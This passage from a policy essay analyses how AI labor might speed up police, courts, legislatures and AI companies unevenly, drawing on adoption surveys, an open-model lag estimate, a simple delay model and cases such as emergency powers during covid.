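*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organization RAND, sets out the opposing view. Future AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people might learn how a particular organization works, solve the problems that hold up its own deployment and improve on the job. A police force could then ask it to connect incompatible databases and write the training course, instead of spending two years looking for contractors. Competition between companies or countries would add to the pressure to let it do this work.

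Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that many of the limits lie outside the AI system, so a better system does not remove them. Air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although everyone can see the harm in not modernizing it. Changing laws and organizations often requires many people to act together, and they may not agree. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself repeatedly.

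Sarma and colleagues call the evidence mixed. In one trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them faster. But the trial used tools from early 2025, so it is little evidence of what AI can do now. Sarma and colleagues also doubt that today's adoption figures can settle the question, because the dispute is about systems far more capable than the ones people are adopting now.

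Their own working method is a small example. Language models wrote most of the text from the researchers' outlines. The drafts contained outdated facts and some references to papers that did not exist, so each coauthor checked every reference, and the text still went through RAND's usual review. AI shortened the drafting much more than the checking, so an organization that did not care whether its references were real could have saved more time by skipping the checks.

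The two views are partly about different obstacles. AI might well connect a police force's databases in a few weeks but still be unable to give the force permission to search them.

### What the adoption figures count

Surveys of AI use produce very different figures because they count different things. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports the share of businesses that used AI in the previous two weeks. In November 2025 the bureau stopped asking about AI used "in producing goods or services" and began asking about "any business function", so earlier figures are not comparable. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper based on the same survey, also weights businesses by number of employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey of individuals. *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public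 Sector* (Makridis) reports Gallup polling that separates government workers from others.

| What the survey counts | Period | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | To May 3, 2026 | 19.8% | U.S. Census Bureau |
| The same, for businesses with at least 250 employees | December 2025 to May 2026 | 37% | U.S. Census Bureau |
| Businesses that used AI, weighted by number of employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
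| People who use generative AI for work | November 2025 | About 41% | Allen |
| Public-sector workers who use AI at least a few times a year | Late 2025 | 43% (private sector: 41%) | Makridis |
| Public-sector workers who use AI daily or several times a week | Late 2025 | 21% (private sector: 25%) | Makridis |

In Gallup's figures, American government workers seem to be not far behind private-sector workers in using AI, though only 37% say their organization has a clear AI strategy, compared with 53% in the private sector. But the figures group police analysts with parks clerks, and they include people who only occasionally ask a chatbot to tidy up an email. A clerk who does that has access to AI, but nobody has connected it to a government database. Most of these surveys therefore measure how quickly people get AI more than how quickly agencies integrate it.

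Researchers also disagree about whether AI is spreading unusually fast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that Americans have adopted it faster than they adopted the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such comparisons ignore how much people use a technology. About 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but its use took up only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. A personal computer also cost much more than a chatbot account.

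### How long challengers wait for a model

Challengers can get AI without a company's continuing consent by downloading an *open-weight* model, one whose developer lets anyone run a copy. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that these models are only months behind the best closed ones. If that is right, a challenger waits at most those months for a given capability, plus any time the closed model's developer kept it secret. The estimate is rough, and it supports their argument that restricting access to models gains little time.

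A gap of a few months may matter more as AI improves faster. Sarma and colleagues cite a measure of the longest tasks that AI agents can complete half the time, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If open models are *g* months behind and the length doubles every *d* months, they can handle tasks

2^(−g/d)

times as long as the best closed models can. With a gap of six months and a doubling time of seven, that is a little over half as long. If the doubling time fell to four months, the same gap would leave open models with tasks about a third as long. So challengers could keep getting each capability after the same wait and still fall further behind at any given moment.

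Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organizational adoption. A small group could use a downloaded model to break into a ministry's network without procurement approval. But a group that wants to govern has to run the ministry afterwards, and for that it needs staff and records like everyone else. More capable AI may therefore shorten a challenger's path to disruption much more than its path to political control.

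Insiders at an AI company don't have to wait for a release to use a new model. Sarma and colleagues describe a possible future in which AI improves rapidly inside laboratories while the rest of the economy adopts it slowly, leaving outsiders with little idea of what the newest systems can do. Slow diffusion would then not reassure anyone worried about a company's leaders, because their private lead would grow while auditors were still learning to use last year's model.

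### Which delays would more labor remove?

An organization's delay can be split into *W*, the months of work that AI could do, and *F*, the months that AI can't shorten. If AI does that work *k* times as fast as people, and the work and the waiting do not overlap, the delay becomes

W/k + F.

Increasing *k* does not reduce *F*, the fixed waiting time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a police agency and a court each need 20 months. The agency has 18 months of work and 2 of fixed waiting, while the court has 5 months of work and 15 of fixed waiting. If AI makes the work five times as fast, the agency needs 5.6 months and the court needs 16, so the agency finishes more than ten months earlier.

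In the timing model, a countermeasure is in time by A + E − R months, where A is the actor's deployment lag, E its further time to entrench itself, and R the time until the countermeasure is in force. Speeding up everyone's work by the same factor changes that margin by

(1 − 1/k) × (work in R − work in A − work in E).

The response gains only if it contains more months of such work than the actor's two stages combined. Suppose that in the starting case, where the margin was 6 months, A contains 10 months of this work, R contains 5 and E contains none. AI that is five times as fast cuts the margin to 2 months. If E also contains some of this work, perhaps because the actor has to prepare thousands of prosecutions, the countermeasure could easily be late. If an institution waits until it sees the capability in use, A cancels out as before, and the response gains only if it contains more of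 this work than E does.

The table applies this to six kinds of organization. Its entries are analysis based on the cases in earlier sections, not measurements.

| Actor | Main source of delay | Would more skilled labor shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Police agencies | Connecting records, training operators and checking results | Yes, a lot, though officers still have to make the arrests |
| Armies | Buying machines and reorganizing units around them | Partly. Planning and training would go faster, but factories and reluctant officers would still hold things up |
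| Armed groups | Getting equipment, money and records | Partly. AI could stand in for scarce engineers, but not for the state's files |
| AI companies | Lack of legal authority and armed force | Very little, since they already have plenty of AI labor |
| Courts | Waiting for someone entitled to sue, then for replies, hearings and appeals | Somewhat. Research and drafting would go faster |
| Legislatures | Finding a majority and, in some countries, overcoming a veto | Very little, unless the members disagree only because they lack information |

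The entries are averages, so a particular organization may not fit them. A court with a backlog of simple cases could gain a lot from AI, while a police agency whose officers distrust the software may gain little. The comparison also assumes that everyone gets equally good AI, but a ministry with a large budget can probably buy more of it than a trial judge can.

### When courts and legislatures use AI

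Some of the slowest responses in earlier sections included work that AI could speed up. The British government's consultation on facial recognition was open for ten weeks, and the government then took nearly nine more months to reply. AI could sort and summarize the submissions in days. It could not have made the ten weeks much shorter, because the public needed time to hear about the consultation and write. Ministers may also have spent some of the nine months deciding what they wanted, and a faster summary would not necessarily have shortened that.

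Lawsuits involve even more fixed waiting. Timothy Carpenter's challenge to the collection of his phone records went through a trial court and an appeals court before it reached the Supreme Court, and each side was entitled to answer the other at every stage. Removing those steps would save years, but a government could more easily misuse a court that gave the losing side no chance to appeal.

AI has already created extra work for judges. In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. They later told the Senate that their staff had used AI to help draft the rulings, and that the drafts had gone out before the usual review. Lawyers use the same tools. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that because legal services are so competitive, higher productivity can lead both sides to escalate, with little benefit to society. If each side files twice as many arguments, a judge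 with an AI assistant may decide cases no faster than before.

Courts can move quickly when their rules let them. A federal judge blocked the deployment of National Guard troops to the Chicago area within days of the lawsuit. A procedure for urgent cases and a clear existing law made that speed possible without new technology. A legislature that wants courts to keep up with AI-equipped agencies could therefore do more by widening the right to sue or setting deadlines for urgent cases than by buying software for judges.

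AI can help legislatures draft laws faster, but they still have to vote on them. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance on water meters, and its sponsor revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. The ordinance passed easily because nobody objected to the policy. The American bill to restrict Mobile Fortify had enough drafters, and a better-written version would face the same majority and the same president.

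AI saves a larger share of lawmaking time where a law needs few people's consent. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that it would use AI to help write and revise laws, and said it expected this to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. Its rulers can issue laws without winning a vote in an elected parliament, so drafting and review make up more of the total time. More than half of the country's working-age people use AI, one of the highest rates in the world, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Countries where laws restrain the government least may therefore see the largest speedup in lawmaking.

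AI could help a legislature most by spotting things its staff would miss. US agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, and a small committee staff can't follow up on all of them. An AI system could compare each year's list with contracts and budgets and pick out police projects that had grown or lost their safeguards. In the timing model, the legislature is then warned earlier, which helps even if votes take as long as before. This works only if agencies have to hand over accurate records, and it doesn't help with programs they are allowed to keep secret.

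### Agencies that wait for permission

Law can also slow an executive agency, and AI labor then helps the agency as little as it helps a legislature without a majority. In February 2023 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down provisions in Hesse and Hamburg that let the police analyze pooled data automatically. Hamburg's police had not started using such a system and lost their legal basis for doing so, which more programmers could not have fixed. Police in Hesse, who already had software from Palantir, could continue for a few months under tighter limits while the state wrote a new law.

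The best objection to the idea that AI will always speed up the executive more is that, where rules bind an agency, its fixed delay can be as long as a court's. Such rules can also be excessive. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley's complaint that American government has a "procedure fetish", which makes agencies perform badly and lose public trust. The same approval process may slow tax refunds and also limit mass surveillance.

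How much protection a rule gives depends on who can remove it. Makridis notes that US agencies used to treat AI mainly as a risk to manage, which sometimes slowed adoption. The Trump administration changed this approach through a White House memorandum, M-25-21, which needed no vote. Homeland Security likewise dropped its own limits on facial recognition before approving Mobile Fortify. Hamburg's police, by contrast, could not overrule the Constitutional Court.

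AI also makes waiving a procedure more tempting. In the invented example, the police agency's two months of fixed waiting were a tenth of its original delay. Once AI has shortened the other steps, those two months are more than a third of the remaining delay. A minister who used to have little to gain from skipping a review would now find it one of the main causes of delay.

### Emergencies

An emergency gives a government a reason to skip normal procedures, and voters may accept that reason. Kapoor and Narayanan warn about emergency declarations and executive orders that bypass normal democratic processes. They explain that American policymaking has so many points at which someone can block a measure that action by the president alone looks like the way around them. They are writing about restrictions on AI companies, but their explanation applies more widely.

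Israel's use of phone tracking during the covid pandemic illustrates the timing well, although it did not depend on new AI. In March 2020 a parliamentary committee wanted more time to consider a plan to let the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, trace the movements of infected people. The government then approved the plan overnight through emergency regulations. The Shin Bet could begin almost at once because it already collected phone data to fight terrorism. Within six weeks the Supreme Court ruled that the tracking could not continue without legislation. Parliament then passed a law that allowed it, and in 2021 the court limited it mainly to people who did not cooperate with contact tracers.

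The court acted much faster than in an ordinary case, and the government obeyed. Even so, the court took weeks, while the executive had needed only one night. AI could have helped the judges read the filings, but their ruling would still have come well after the tracking began.

Legislatures can also act quickly, as Britain's did in March 2020, when the Coronavirus Act, which ran to more than 300 pages, became law six days after it was introduced. Parliament did this without language models because the government wanted the law and the opposition did not try to stop it. Most of the act gave ministers and officials new powers. A bill to take powers away from ministers in an emergency would rarely move so fast, because ministers usually control the timetable or at least many of the votes.

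In return for acting quickly, Parliament got limits on the act's temporary powers. Most were due to expire after two years, and members could vote every six months on whether to keep them. Parliament could insist on these limits because ministers needed a new law. An agency that waives its own procedures doesn't need Parliament's approval, so no one can insist on an expiry date.
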